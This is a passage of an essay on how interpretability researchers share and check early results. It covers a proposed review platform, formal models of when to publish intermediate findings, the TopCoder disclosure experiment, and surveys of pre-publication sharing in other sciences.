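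Lan and colleagues propose a website where researchers could post replications, failed experiments, unfinished results or an objection to a single plot, and where others could comment on them or continue the work at any time. The site would operate alongside peer review. An important claim could have its own page, with links to the evidence and assumptions it depends on. If any of these proved false, the software would mark down every claim that relied on it and alert the people following those claims. Users would gradually turn the most useful checks into written guidelines, which professional auditors could apply. AI agents would help trace long chains of claims and rerun code, and people would check the agents' work.

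Lan and colleagues invent a medical study to show what an audit might look like. In it, a model reads short patient descriptions and flags possible heart attacks as urgent. The study's researchers replace the key symptoms in a description so that the model no longer flags it, then copy one component's activation from the original run into the altered run. If the probability of "urgent" goes back up, they conclude the component matters to the decision.

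The auditors pin down the exact model, code and data, and they reproduce the main plots. Everything looks sound except the measure of success. Suppose the model gives equal scores to "urgent", "non-urgent" and "unclear", so that each has a probability of one third. If copying the activation only rules out "unclear", the probability of "urgent" rises to one half, yet the model still doesn't prefer it to "non-urgent". The auditors therefore use the difference between the two scores:

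Δ = z(urgent) − z(non-urgent)

In the example, Δ is zero before and after. In the invented study, several components that had seemed important turn out to have little effect on Δ or to push it the wrong way, and the auditors reject the central claim.

An audit like this takes nine steps, which is reasonable for a tool that hospitals might use but far too much for a page of lab notes. Even the lighter reviewing on the website would need a lot of unpaid work. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that checking other people's results brings little prestige and that they have no users yet. They hope that researchers will build public portfolios of reviews, as programmers do with their code. Somebody would also have to verify experts, filter spam and decide who governs the guidelines. Thorough checks on the largest models may be too expensive for anyone to run.

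The group-operations example doesn't support the plan as well as Lan and colleagues suggest. It shows that two papers can pass peer review and still contradict each other, but Wu and colleagues resolved the conflict in an ordinary third paper, without any new platform. A comment page might have drawn attention to the problem sooner, but someone would still have had to do the research, and Wu and colleagues presumably did it partly because it could lead to a paper.

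The best argument for ordinary peer review is that an editor assigns referees even to a dull paper, whereas volunteers tend to review papers that are already being discussed. The best evidence on how much referees improve a paper comes from other sciences, where people have compared preprints with their journal versions.

There is also a case against requiring more checks for informal notes. In its list of open problems, Anthropic's team deliberately set a low bar for what it would post. Researchers would share fewer ideas if every half-page note needed several random seeds, a null baseline and a tidy repository. It may also be too early to standardise methods that could be obsolete in two years. Lan and colleagues reply that the guidelines should be minimal and easy to change, and that general methods such as copying activations between runs are likely to last. If a study couldn't meet a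 guideline, they would mark its claims as uncertain rather than reject it.

A modest version of this would suit lab notes well. Authors could state in one line whether they picked the examples by hand, whether they tried a random baseline, and whether the code is public. They wouldn't have to run extra experiments, and readers would learn more from that line than from the standard request to treat the note like remarks at a lab meeting.

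### Finding the notes at all

Readers have to know about a note before they can check it. Much of the criticism of interpretability papers is in forum threads, Discord servers and private messages. Lan and colleagues complain that newcomers have trouble finding it there and that owners can delete it. They add that language models may not have seen this material in training, so asking a chatbot may not help either.

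Even people who set out to count a company's research can miss its notes if the company's website doesn't list them as papers. The compilers of one count of AI companies' safety papers searched titles on arXiv, the main preprint server, for keywords and checked the papers listed on each company's website. They included Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* because Anthropic's site lists them as papers, but left out Google DeepMind's April 2024 progress update, which a researcher at that company considered of comparable standard. They also missed several of Google DeepMind's full preprints. When the researcher pointed out the omissions, the compilers reasonably decided not to add the missing items, since adjusting the list for one company would have made the comparison inconsistent.

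The problem is likely to grow, because small studies have become very cheap. Lin, Chanin and Hanna wrote on Neuronpedia's blog in April 2026 (*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*) that a few dollars and a good prompt are often enough to build an interpretability tool or start a project. They saw that the results were hard to find and poorly organised, so they opened the Interpretability Explorer, a public index of tools, papers, replications and other resources. Entries are grouped by topic, and anyone can add one. Editors were still filling in the index when it opened.

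Readers of early notes often want to know whether anyone has tried to repeat a result, and an index like this could help them find out. But the Explorer accepts a wide range of material, including blog posts, notebooks and videos, and a listing doesn't mean that an expert has checked the work.

AI tools also reduce the work of checking results. The same post features a program by Zach Goldfine, who was learning interpretability from an online course. Users ask a coding agent to replicate a paper on a model of their choice, which can run on a laptop, and then submit the result to a shared collection. Goldfine's first attempt was a draft replication of an Anthropic paper about emotion concepts, using six open models. If this works, replication could become routine for the many small results that nobody would spend a week replicating.

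But an agent can misread a method or make a coding error, just as Bloom did, so someone has to check its replication too. A run may cost a few dollars, but checking it still takes an expert's time. Lin and colleagues plan to list the program's replications in the Explorer and look forward to comparing them with replications done by hand. Until someone makes that comparison, a reader who finds a failed replication in the index won't know whether to doubt the original result or the agent.

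## Formal models of when to share an intermediate result

Nobody can check a finding or build on it until its author releases it, but the author may have good reasons to wait. By the summer of 1958, the physicists Schawlow and Townes had worked out on paper how a laser would function. They could have kept the idea to themselves while they tried to build one, but they published it and applied for a patent. A competitor, Gould, filed a similar application the following March and was too late. But the publication started a race among American laboratories and gave them a design to work from. Another scientist, Maiman, built the first working laser in May 1960.

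Boyer (2014), in *Is a bird in the hand worth two in the bush?*, asks when a scientist should publish one step of a longer project. The answer depends on priority credit, the recognition a researcher gets for being first to publish a result. A team that publishes the first step collects the credit for it but gives up its lead on the next. If the team withholds the step, it keeps its lead, but a rival may publish the same result first and take the credit.

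### An example with two teams

In this example, which uses invented numbers, two teams must each solve two stages in order. Each team takes a month on average to solve a stage, and its chance of solving it on a given day doesn't depend on how long it has been trying. So while both teams are working, each is equally likely to finish its stage next, and one of them does so after half a month on average. The first stage earns credit c and the second earns 1. Team A has just solved the first stage, and team B has not.

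If A publishes, it gets c at once. Both teams then work on the final stage and A has an even chance of winning, so its expected payoff is c + 1/2.

If A hides its result, it works on the final stage while B is still on the first. Half the time A finishes first and collects c + 1. The other half, B solves the first stage first. If B then publishes, it takes c, and A is left with an even chance at the final stage. A can therefore expect:

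½ · (c + 1) + ½ · ½ = c/2 + 3/4

Publishing is better if c + 1/2 is more than c/2 + 3/4, which means c has to be above 1/2.

Now suppose B would hide the first stage too, and whoever finishes the final stage takes both credits. If A publishes, it still expects c + 1/2, because B has nothing left to hide. If A hides and B catches up, they race for the whole c + 1, so A can expect:

½ · (c + 1) + ½ · ½ · (c + 1) = ¾ · (c + 1)

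Publishing now is worthwhile only if c is above 1. A can wait longer when its rival is secretive, because that rival won't claim the first credit as soon as it catches up.

| | B would publish the first stage | B would hide it |
|---|---|---|
| A publishes | c + 1/2 | c + 1/2 |
| A hides | c/2 + 3/4 | 3c/4 + 3/4 |
| Publishing pays A if | c > 1/2 | c > 1 |

Everyone else mostly cares when the final result arrives. If A publishes, both teams work on the final stage and the expected wait is 0.5 months. If A hides its result, one of the teams finishes its current stage after 0.5 months on average. Half the time that team is B, which has only solved the first stage again, and the two teams then need another 0.5 months on average to finish the final stage. The expected wait is therefore 0.5 + ½ · 0.5 = 0.75 months. Publishing saves a quarter of a month on average whatever c is, but a team that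 cares only about credit will ignore this.

### How much credit the first stage needs

Boyer studied two equally good scientists who try to solve a chain of steps. In every time interval, each scientist has the same probability of success, p. A scientist who reads a rival's publication catches up completely. Boyer chose this assumption because it exaggerates the disadvantage of publishing, so a result in favour of publishing could not be due to a generous set-up. He then compared publishing each step as soon as it is solved with publishing nothing until the end.

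If all steps are equally hard and equally valuable, even a selfish scientist does better by publishing at once. But with two steps worth v₁ and v₂, hiding the first is better when:

v₂ > v₁ · (2 − p)/(1 − p)

When research is hard, p is close to zero, and hiding the first result is better only if the final step is worth more than twice as much as the first, which matches the threshold of c = 1/2 in the example. If p is 0.5, the final step has to be worth more than three times as much. Boyer found a similar rule for difficulty. When two hard steps earn equal credit, hiding is better if a scientist is more than about twice as likely to solve the second step in a given interval as the first.

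Real fields have more than two competitors, and some are better than others. Banerjee, Goel and Krishnaswamy (2016), in *Re-incentivizing Discovery*, allowed for any number of researchers with different abilities, and let them delay publication for as long as they liked. (They first presented the work in 2014, apparently without knowing of Boyer's.) In the simplest version, R is the credit for a stage and s is how easy it is. Sharing everything at once is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to change policy, if every earlier stage u and later stage v satisfy:

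(Rᵤ · sᵤ)/(Rᵥ · sᵥ) ≥ α

The product R · s measures credit relative to the time a stage takes, and α is the strongest team's share of all teams' combined ability. With two equal teams, α is 1/2, which gives the threshold from the example when the stages are equally hard. With ten equal teams, the first stage needs to earn only a tenth of the final credit for teams to share it, because a team that hides its result is likely to be overtaken by one of the other nine. If one team has three quarters of the ability, the first stage needs to earn three quarters of the final credit, because the strongest team has the strongest incentive to hide its results.

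By its own estimate, Anthropic had about a third of the field's full-time positions in April 2024. If ability were proportional to headcount and everyone were racing to solve the same problem, an early note would have to earn about a third of the credit for an equally hard final result before Anthropic would benefit from sharing it. Headcount is a crude measure of ability, and the teams were not all in one race, but the calculation suggests that the largest team has the most to gain from waiting.

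Banerjee and colleagues also considered groups that share results and credit among themselves but not with outsiders. To ensure that no such group gains by keeping secrets, they replace α with the combined share of everyone except the weakest competitor. For ten equal teams, this raises the requirement from 0.1 to 0.9. Credit that is high enough to make a lone team publish may be far too low to make a group share its results with outsiders. This is relevant to interpretability, where researchers often hear about each other's work before it is public.

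The more teams there are, the more time they can save by sharing. Suppose ten equal teams face 20 stages, each of which would take one team a month on average. If they share every solution, they should finish in about two months. If they all hide their solutions, the field has to wait until the luckiest team has solved all 20 alone.

### Whether secrecy can last

Even if sharing is an equilibrium, secrecy might be one too, and a field could get stuck in it. The philosopher Michael Strevens argued that scientists are in a dilemma of this general kind: all would be better off if all shared their work before publication, but each has an incentive not to. They would therefore need something like a social contract. Heesen (2017), in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, replied that ordinary credit is often enough. ("Communism" is the sociologist Robert Merton's name for the norm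 that scientific findings belong to the community.)

Heesen used almost the same game as Banerjee, Goel and Krishnaswamy but required each stage to earn at least as much credit, relative to its difficulty, as any later stage. In the two-team example, this means c must be at least 1. Under this stricter condition, he proved the stronger result that sharing is the only equilibrium and that a team that deviates from it loses credit. He also showed that researchers will eventually share nearly all the time without calculating any of this, if they mostly repeat what they did last time, occasionally try something else and keep whatever earned more credit.

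He also gave an example that fails the condition. Two equal scientists get 16 units of credit for each stage, but the second stage takes a third as long as the first. If both publish the first stage, each expects 16. If only one hides it, that scientist expects 17 and the other 15. So both hide it, and each again expects 16, but the project takes about 19 per cent longer on average than if both had published.

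The first stage may earn less than Heesen's condition requires but still enough to make publishing worthwhile against a rival who publishes. In the two-team example, this happens when c is between 1/2 and 1. If c is 0.8, Team A expects 1.3 from publishing. It expects 1.15 from hiding if it thinks B would publish, and 1.35 if it thinks B would hide, so it publishes in the first case and hides in the second. Because the team in front does best to copy its rival's habit, either habit can sustain itself.

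But secrecy is less stable than publishing, because it lasts only if A knows it is ahead and B keeps hiding its result after catching up. That is not in B's interest, since B would then expect 1.3 from publishing and only 0.9 from racing A for both credits. Heesen (2017) reasons this way in *The Incentive to Share in the Intermediate Results Game*, his technical companion to the article, working backwards from the last decision to the first. If two equal teams had to choose a fixed policy before they knew who would be ahead, publishing would be the only equilibrium whenever c was above 1/2.

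With three equal teams, secrecy can sustain itself without anyone making this mistake. Keep the same rates, and suppose each team chooses in advance whether to publish or hide the first stage. If the other two publish, the third should publish when c is above 1/3. If all three hide, each expects (c + 1)/3. A team that breaks ranks and publishes gets c + 1/3, provided it solves the first stage before a rival has finished both. It has a 1/3 chance of solving the first stage before anyone else. If it doesn't, it has another 1/3 chance after one rival has moved ahead, and if the third team solves the stage next, a last 1/3 chance after that. In total this comes to:

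1/3 + 2/3 · (1/3 + 1/3 · 1/3) = 17/27

A team therefore gains by departing from the others' habit only if 17/27 · (c + 1/3) is more than (c + 1)/3, which requires c to be above 5/12. If c is between 1/3 and 5/12, no team gains by being the first to change, whichever habit the teams have. Within this narrow range, two fields with identical rewards could have opposite customs.

A few leaders can get a secretive field to share results. Banerjee and colleagues showed that when credit is proportional to difficulty, sharing is the only equilibrium if a group commits to it in advance and the group's combined ability at least matches that of any other single competitor. They mention Polymath, a project in which mathematicians solve problems together in public. A core group committed to open discussion first, and others joined. Google DeepMind started its own progress updates after Anthropic did,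 which fits this pattern, though one case of imitation is weak evidence for the theory.

### Results too small to publish, and failures

In all these models, each stage is large enough to publish. Boyer deliberately excluded smaller outcomes such as a first successful computation. Strevens objected that this leaves out much of what scientists would like each other to share, including raw data and details of methods. Heesen answered that scientists share such material much less often anyway, and that anyone who wants more of it shared should give credit for it.

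Many interpretability notes report steps that researchers do not think are worth a paper. Boyer imagined a new journal that accepted half-steps, each worth half as much as a full one. By the same reasoning as before, scientists should publish those too. He thought the effort of writing, reviewing and finding so many small papers would set the limit. *Circuits Updates* is quite close to such a journal, and the difficulty of finding notes is one of the burdens he had in mind. But the argument holds only if half-steps bring real credit. If colleagues give no credit for a note, a team that still hopes to win the final stage should keep its result secret.

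The models also leave out failure, because in them somebody eventually solves every stage. Heesen acknowledged this and left it to future research. The omission is serious for interpretability, where some of the most useful early notes reported that a method did not work.

A team that has given up on a problem has no lead to protect, so it should publish if it would get any credit at all. Google DeepMind's team behaved this way when it moved away from SAEs.

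### Errors in the shared result

The models so far assume that every published result is correct. Heesen (2018), in *Why the Reward Structure of Science Makes Reproducibility Problems Inevitable*, dropped this assumption and was much less optimistic. He argued that the rewards of science push researchers towards speed and impact at the expense of reproducibility, that this probably applies to a wide range of research, and that the proposed remedies won't fully solve the problem. Heesen (2025) supplied the proofs in *Expediting the Flow of Knowledge Versus Rushing into Print*.

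Another example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Two careful teams each have an even chance of publishing first, and 10 per cent of their results are wrong. One team then starts skipping checks and works 25 per cent faster. This raises its chance of being first to 56 per cent, but 20 per cent of its results are now wrong. If readers find every error and withdraw the credit, the team's chance of earning lasting credit falls slightly, from 45 to 44 per cent. If readers find only half the errors, that chance rises from 47.5 to 50 per cent. In this example, skipping checks improves the team's chance of lasting credit unless readers catch nearly all the errors.

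*Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that giving credit for priority systematically discourages replication, because whoever comes second gets little or none.

Sharing can also remove a check on errors that secrecy provides by accident. In the two-team example, publishing saves a quarter of a month only because B does not have to solve the first stage again. If B had solved it independently, it might have found that A's answer was wrong. Once A publishes, both teams will build on any mistake in that answer unless B tests the result itself, as Google DeepMind's team did with ghost grads.

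Labelling a result as preliminary should help, because readers then know to repeat the work before relying on it. But a team might lose less credit for a mistake in a lab note labelled preliminary than for the same mistake in a paper. It would then have less reason to check the note, unless it also got less credit when the note was right.

### When everyone hears early

Sharing may also lead too many people to work on the same thing. Banerjee and colleagues call it herding when every researcher chooses the same stage. When several stages are open at once, the conditions they set to guarantee sharing can also cause herding. For example, ten specialists might have ten independent tasks, with each specialist solving their own task at a rate of one a month and any other task at a ninth of that rate. If all ten work on one task at a time, their combined rate is two a month, and they take an average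 of five months to finish, compared with about 2.9 months if each works only on their own task.

This loss depends on specialization. If the same researchers are better at every task and credit is exactly proportional to difficulty, they have no reason to prefer one open task over another, and there is no loss. Otherwise, herding can make the work take longer than under the best plan, by a factor of at most the number of tasks, however many researchers there are.

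The philosopher Kevin Zollman raised a different worry in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). In his model, scientists repeatedly choose between two methods without knowing which is better, and learn from their own results and those of their contacts. Groups whose members had fewer contacts took longer to agree but were more likely to settle on the better method.

Suppose everyone knows that the old method works 50 per cent of the time, but nobody knows yet that a new one works 60 per cent of the time. The first team to try the new method ten times has about a one in six chance of seeing four successes or fewer. If everybody hears of such a result at once and returns to the old method, nobody will collect the data that would correct the mistake. If only a few people hear of it, others will keep trying the new method and probably discover that it is better.

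In 2017, Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor varied the settings of Zollman's model and found that less communication helps only in a narrow range of conditions. It helps mainly when the problem is very hard to learn about, because there are few scientists, each gets little data, and the two methods are almost equally good. In other conditions, the scientists lose little or nothing by sharing their results with everyone, and they agree sooner.

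In 2023, interpretability had few researchers and no settled test of success, so it was perhaps closer to those hard conditions than most sciences are. Zollman's mechanism could therefore have helped draw researchers toward SAEs, along with the hype and the free tools. In his model, scientists can preserve diversity without keeping results secret, as long as some keep testing the less popular method.

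### Lab teams and students

Salaried lab teams fit some of these assumptions well. Banerjee and colleagues had in mind professional researchers committed to their topic, which describes a company team with assigned goals. The models also require researchers to decide based on average outcomes, and a company team can do this because it runs many projects and can tolerate losing a few races.

The assumption about credit fits companies less well. In every model, the winner publishes the final stage because an unpublished result earns nothing, but a company can profit from a result it never publishes. Its managers may also care about recruitment, products and what competitors learn. Bright and Heesen, in *To Be Scientific Is To Be Communist*, treat commercial research as distinct from academic research and suggest that the norm of sharing work widely for public scrutiny is what makes research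 scientific. You could add the value of recruitment to c, as a good note may attract applicants. But comparing c with the final credit won't give the right answer for a company whose best option is permanent secrecy.

On the other hand, a large lab gives away less by publishing than a researcher does in Boyer's model, where the rival catches up completely. Outsiders who read a note from Anthropic still don't have its private models or infrastructure.

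Heesen assumes that researchers want credit because it advances their careers. This assumption fits students better, since it is most obviously true of people without a permanent job. Students are also usually a small part of the competition, so modest credit should be enough to make publishing worthwhile for them.

But a student with one project and one chance at a job might sensibly publish even if hiding is worth slightly more on average. Suppose c is 0.4 in the two-team example, and the rival publishes. Hiding the first stage is worth 0.95 on average, against 0.9 for publishing it. But if the student hides it, there is a one in four chance that the rival publishes it first and then wins the final stage too, leaving the student with nothing. A student who publishes gets at least 0.4.

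Boyer also studied a race that ends on a fixed date, such as a job application deadline, rather than with the final result. If the steps are equally hard and valuable, publishing each one immediately is never worse than waiting, whatever happens, so even a very cautious student should do it. This assumes that the application's readers give credit for intermediate steps. An interpretability team that follows the forums may well give it, but a university committee that counts only papers may give none, so c would be zero.

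## A field experiment on sharing before the work is finished

Formal models show what researchers should do if they want credit and know the odds. *“Open” disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2015) reports a programming contest designed to find out what people do in practice. Three groups worked on the same problem under different sharing rules. The group that had to share everything immediately produced the best program, but fewer of its members took part and they tried fewer approaches. The contest did not involve neural networks, so its relevance to interpretability depends on how similar the two kinds of work are.

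### The contest

The problem came from Harvard Medical School. Immune cells assemble each antibody gene from three segments, one from each of three known sets, and often add, lose or change a few letters of DNA. Biologists who sequence such a gene want to know which segments it came from. In *Prize-based contests can provide solutions to computational biology problems*, Lakhani, Boudreau and colleagues (2013) describe removing all the biology from the problem so that any good programmer could try it. Contestants had to write a program that took 100,000 strings of letters, each built from three known pieces with some errors, and identified the pieces in each one.

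The score combined accuracy with speed. Contestants could submit as many programs as they liked, and an automatic system scored each one. The organisers kept a separate set of strings for the final scores, so that nobody could win by tuning a program to the test.

Boudreau and Lakhani recruited 733 people through TopCoder, a website where programmers compete for prizes. They ranked them by their skill ratings from earlier contests, went down the list three at a time, and randomly assigned one person from each three to each group. The groups had 244 or 245 members each and followed these rules for two weeks:

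- The closed group worked under final disclosure. Its members could see each other's scores but not their code, and anyone who discussed the problem with a competitor faced disqualification.
- The open group worked under intermediate disclosure. As soon as someone submitted a program, everyone else in the group could read the code and reuse it.
- The mixed group followed the closed rules in the first week and the open rules in the second, when the first week's programs also became visible.

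The prize pool was $6,000, or $1,000 per group per week. (An entry form on the website of the Innovation Growth Lab, which keeps a database of such trials, gives both $6,000 and $18,000, but only the lower figure matches the payouts.) In the closed group, the five best programs each week won between $50 and $500. In the open group, these prizes were halved, and the rest of the money went to people whose code the winners had used. Contestants named the programs they had drawn on and estimated how much of their own code came from each. Their answers did not affect their own prizes for the best programs.

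### Participation and effort

| | Closed | Mixed | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Programs submitted | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Times someone opened another person's code | 0 | 654 | 1,359 |
| Distinct approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score (out of 100) | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Score reached by the top tenth | 47 | 61 | 94 |
| Score reached by the top quarter | 24 | 39 | 38 |
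| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

Nineteen per cent of members in the closed group submitted at least one program, compared with 14 per cent in the open group. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in nine, by a simple test. Boudreau and Lakhani call the difference significant and report that it becomes more so when they adjust for skill.

The drop in effort is clearer. Active members of the closed group submitted about seven programs each, and those in the open group about three. (The paper also gives 3.9 for the open group, but 99 programs from 33 people is 3, which fits the 56 per cent drop reported in the text.) The open group also reported working fewer hours, 10.0 against 14.1. Only 60 per cent of participants answered that question, and Lakhani and colleagues give an average of 22 hours for the same contest, so the exact hours are doubtful.

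Boudreau and Lakhani acknowledge that fewer submissions do not necessarily mean less work. In the open group, submitting a program gave it to rivals, so contestants had a reason to wait. Joho the Blog's *[berkman] Karim Lakhani on disclosure policies and innovation* (2014) is a live account of a talk, and its writer warned that it might contain mistakes. It mentions a contestant who admitted holding his code back until the end. He won the top prize in the second week, and other contestants shamed him in the forums.

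According to the same account, Lakhani said the lower effort was contrary to his expectations, although the published paper lists it as a prediction. The result therefore deserves no extra weight for having been predicted.

### Who benefited from the shared code

Thirty of the 33 active members of the open group looked at other people's programs, about 34 times each on average. They did four-fifths of this reading in the first week, and the early and high-scoring programs had the most readers.

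The benefits went mainly to the best performers. The open group's top score and 90th-percentile score were both far higher than the closed group's. Lakhani said in his talk that the overall winner came from the open group and that the next five programs derived from the winner's.

But the median score was slightly lower in the open group, at 11 versus 13. In an earlier version of the study, *Cumulative Innovation & Open Disclosure of Intermediate Results* (2013), Boudreau and Lakhani reported higher average performance under open disclosure. Both results can be true because a few very high scores can raise the mean without changing the median. But the typical participant seems to have gained nothing from being able to read the best code.

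The contest produced useful programs. MegaBLAST, a standard tool from the US National Institutes of Health, identified 72 per cent of the segments correctly and took 15,623 seconds to process a million sequences. Thirty contestants beat its accuracy. Eight reached 80 per cent, which is close to the maximum possible because some sequences had lost the information needed to identify a segment. Among the programs at least as accurate as the existing tools, the three fastest took 16 seconds.

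### Whether sharing narrowed the search

Three computer scientists read all 654 programs and identified ten basic techniques. Boudreau and Lakhani counted each combination of techniques as one approach. The open group tried 19 approaches, about 30 per cent fewer than the closed group's 27.

This count is weak evidence that sharing narrows a search, because the open group also wrote far fewer programs. The open group tried one approach for every five programs, while the closed group tried one for every twelve. The number of approaches is also uncertain. Boudreau and Lakhani count 56 across the whole contest, while Lakhani and colleagues count 89 in the same programs.

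A measure of concentration, the Herfindahl index, depends much less on the number of programs. With sᵢ for the share of a group's programs that use approach i, it is:

H = Σ sᵢ²

If a group divides its programs equally among ten approaches, H is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. The closed group's H was 0.099, close to that even split, while the open group's was 0.149, equivalent to about seven equally popular approaches. People in the open group also tried fewer approaches, an average of 1.67 against 1.96. Their scores tended to rise together, while scores in the closed group went up and down with little pattern. Boudreau and Lakhani accept that lower effort may explain some of the difference, but the concentration suggests that people were also converging on what worked.

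In the open group, if you can read a program that scores 90, you can copy it and try to make it a little faster. A new idea will probably score worse at first, and if it does well, your rivals can copy it. In the closed group, you know that someone has scored 90 but not how, so you have to rely on your own ideas. The closed group's members made many independent attempts, most of them poor. The open group avoided much of this wasted work but gave up the chance that an independent attempt would beat the leading approach.

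The narrower search probably did little harm in this contest. The best programs were already close to the maximum accuracy, so a completely different approach could mainly have improved speed. Two weeks is also a short time for a group to exhaust one approach and regret neglecting the others.

The mixed group kept most of the closed group's participation and variety, reached a higher top score, and had the best median of the three groups. In *Innovation Experiments* (2015), Boudreau and Lakhani write that their results prompted TopCoder to offer a new type of contest, in which people first work independently and then borrow each other's code.

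### Objections to the experiment

Boudreau and Lakhani ran only one group under each rule. They wanted large groups because they were studying who would choose to take part, and this left too few people for repeats. But members of an open group influence each other, so its results depend heavily on a few individuals. If the winner had been in the closed group, the open group might have had neither the best program nor the five derived from it. Matching people by skill makes such an accident less likely but can't rule it out. The researchers expect the trade-offs to apply elsewhere, but caution that the open group's better programs are not a general finding.

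The prizes also differed. A review on Jotwell, a website that discusses new legal scholarship, points out that the open group's payouts for the best programs were lower and that the closed group had no way to earn credit for reused code. People in the open group may have worked less because rivals could read their code or because the top weekly prize was $250 instead of $500. The experiment can't separate these explanations. (Someone who wrote both the best program and the most reused one could still collect from both halves of the pool.)

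The Jotwell reviewer also thought that open rules might attract weak programmers, who could copy a good program at the end, and was surprised that people seemed to borrow so little. Perhaps only skilled programmers could use the best code, or perhaps contestants disapproved of copying. The open group's low median fits either explanation.

About 98 per cent of the contestants were men, and all had joined a site built for competition. In his talk, Lakhani acknowledged the criticism that such a site attracts people not used to sharing. He still expected the results to apply elsewhere, because people compete for rank in many settings, including open-source software.

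Other contests suggest that open rules need not discourage people. *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain* covers 19 contests that the software company MathWorks ran between 1998 and 2012, with every entry free to copy. Prizes were items such as T-shirts, yet participants submitted an average of 21 entries each. That average isn't directly comparable with TopCoder's three, because the people and problems were different, but reputation was evidently enough to keep participants working.

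Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2018) found the same convergence in 14 years of collaborative programming contests (*Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests*). Successful small changes to the leading entry outnumbered successful leaps by 16 to 1, and the variety of solutions fell over time. But without closed contests for comparison, they couldn't show how much of this was due to sharing.

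### When solutions spread more slowly

Perhaps no one has directly replicated the TopCoder experiment. The economics index IDEAS lists a few dozen works that cite it, and none of their titles suggests a replication. The closest later experiment varied who could see a solution rather than when.

In *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) recruited 180 people with training in statistics and gave them prediction problems, such as forecasting a company's weekly sales. Participants chose which variables to include in a model. With 14 variables, there are 2¹⁴, or 16,384, possible models. In each of 15 rounds, a participant could add or remove one variable or copy someone else's whole model.

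In each of eight trials, the researchers gave two groups the same problem and the same starting models. In one group, everyone could see the group's four best models. In the other, each person saw only the models of four neighbours, so a good model took several rounds to reach everyone.

After the first round, the average model was 69 per cent better in the fully connected group than in the group with slower communication. By the end, the slower group had the better average and the better top model in all eight trials. If neither arrangement had an advantage, the chance of one winning all eight trials would be less than 1 per cent. Only the slower groups found the best possible model, which they did in four trials. Both kinds of group spent the same share of their turns exploring, but people in the slower groups started from more varied models.

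This looks like the opposite of the TopCoder result, where the open group found the best program. The setup may explain the difference. Brackbill and Centola chose problems with many solutions that no single change could improve, even though better solutions existed. Their software also returned participants to their previous model whenever a change made it worse, so a group that had copied one mediocre model could get stuck. TopCoder's programmers, by contrast, could combine techniques from several programs or rewrite their code from scratch.

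How people copy may also matter. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) argue in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* that slower communication is better when people copy the most successful person they can see, but worse when they copy the most common solution. They suggest this explains why earlier studies had contradictory results.

### What applies to interpretability

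Boudreau and Lakhani suggest that intermediate disclosure suits problems for which people already know the best approach. In its summary, the Innovation Growth Lab turns this into policy advice: sharing progress is probably more useful when an effective solution exists, and waiting may be better when none does. The contest did not test this advice, because all three groups worked on the same problem. Brackbill and Centola's results give it some indirect support, but their study also used only one kind of problem.

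Interpretability researchers disagree about whether SAEs work and mainly need refining. If they do, sharing training recipes early is the right policy, but if they don't, those recipes may have drawn people away from looking for something better. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have made different bets on this, so they could accept the same advice and still disagree about when to publish.

Interpretability's lack of a single score matters even more. TopCoder's contestants could safely copy the leader because the score measured what the medical school wanted, a fast and accurate program. The usual SAE scores are a less reliable guide, as Anthropic found with its tanh penalty. If everyone copies the leader on one of these scores, the field can improve its numbers without understanding networks any better.

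Early sharing probably reduces effort least among salaried teams, who choose when to publish and don't lose a prize if someone reuses their work. It could affect outsiders more. In the open group, more than 40 people read others' code but never submitted anything, and Boudreau and Lakhani think some may have given up after seeing it. A student who reads that a large laboratory is already working on a problem might also give up on it, though switching to a neglected problem could be good for the field.

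Interpretability notes also give readers less to reuse than TopCoder's programs did. Contestants got complete, working code with a score, whereas Anthropic's transcoder note had no code or measurements. A note like that saves readers less work, but because they can't simply copy it, they may be more likely to develop their own versions.

The mixed group most closely matches current practice, since interpretability teams usually work on an idea privately before they post a note. Its results support trying several approaches separately before sharing them, but one group can't show how long that private stage should last.

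## Surveys and observational studies from other sciences

Unlike TopCoder's contestants, who had to follow their group's sharing rule, academic scientists usually decide for themselves when to share a result. Several teams have studied these decisions and their consequences. None of these studies covers interpretability, and only a few include computer science.

### Who shares early, and why

Jerry Thursby, Carolin Haeussler, Marie Thursby and Lin Jiang surveyed more than 7,100 academic researchers in nine fields and published the results in *Science Advances* in May 2018. According to *Letting the Cat Out of the Bag*, a press release from Georgia Tech, where the Thursbys had taught, more than 67 per cent had disclosed findings before formal publication. The share was highest among mathematicians, at 78 per cent, and lowest among computer scientists, at 43 per cent. Among engineers it was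 about 56 per cent.

Scientists commonly share something before publication, but they rarely share ideas they are still unsure of. Fewer than 7 per cent of the researchers disclosed their work at the conceptual stage, while about 40 per cent typically waited until they were sure it was valid but had not yet submitted a manuscript. Anthropic's transcoder note, which had no measurements, is closer to the first group.

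Their most common reason was to get feedback. Others wanted to claim credit before a rival did, find collaborators or attract people to the field. Marie Thursby said that computer scientists and mathematicians often announce a problem they can't solve in the hope that others will work on related ones, much as Anthropic did with its list of open problems. Some wanted to deter competitors. Chemistry World's *Study reveals that preprints are a force to be reckoned with* quotes Jerry Thursby as astonished that about 30 per cent had at least thought about doing so.

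Those who held back usually did so because they feared being scooped, meaning that a rival would publish the same result first. Researchers in more competitive or more commercial areas disclosed less, and so did assistant professors. Under Boyer's model, a cautious person facing a job deadline should do roughly the opposite, assuming that employers give credit for intermediate steps.

The low figure for computer scientists is surprising, given how many preprints they post. Commercial interests may explain part of it. Carol Tenopir, an information scientist, offered another explanation in Physics World's *Most researchers disclose their results before publication*, which is that major publishers in some fields prohibit early sharing. (The Thursbys and their co-authors did not post a preprint of their own study, because they had to respect journals' embargo rules.)

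The figure may also depend on what counts as disclosure. Georgia Tech describes informal sharing before a researcher publishes or presents the work, but Physics World and Chemistry World include conference talks. In computer science, a conference paper is often the formal publication, so a talk that counts as early disclosure for a biologist might not count for a computer scientist. Ulrich Pöschl, an atmospheric chemist, warned against over-interpreting the survey because there are "so many shades" of disclosure.

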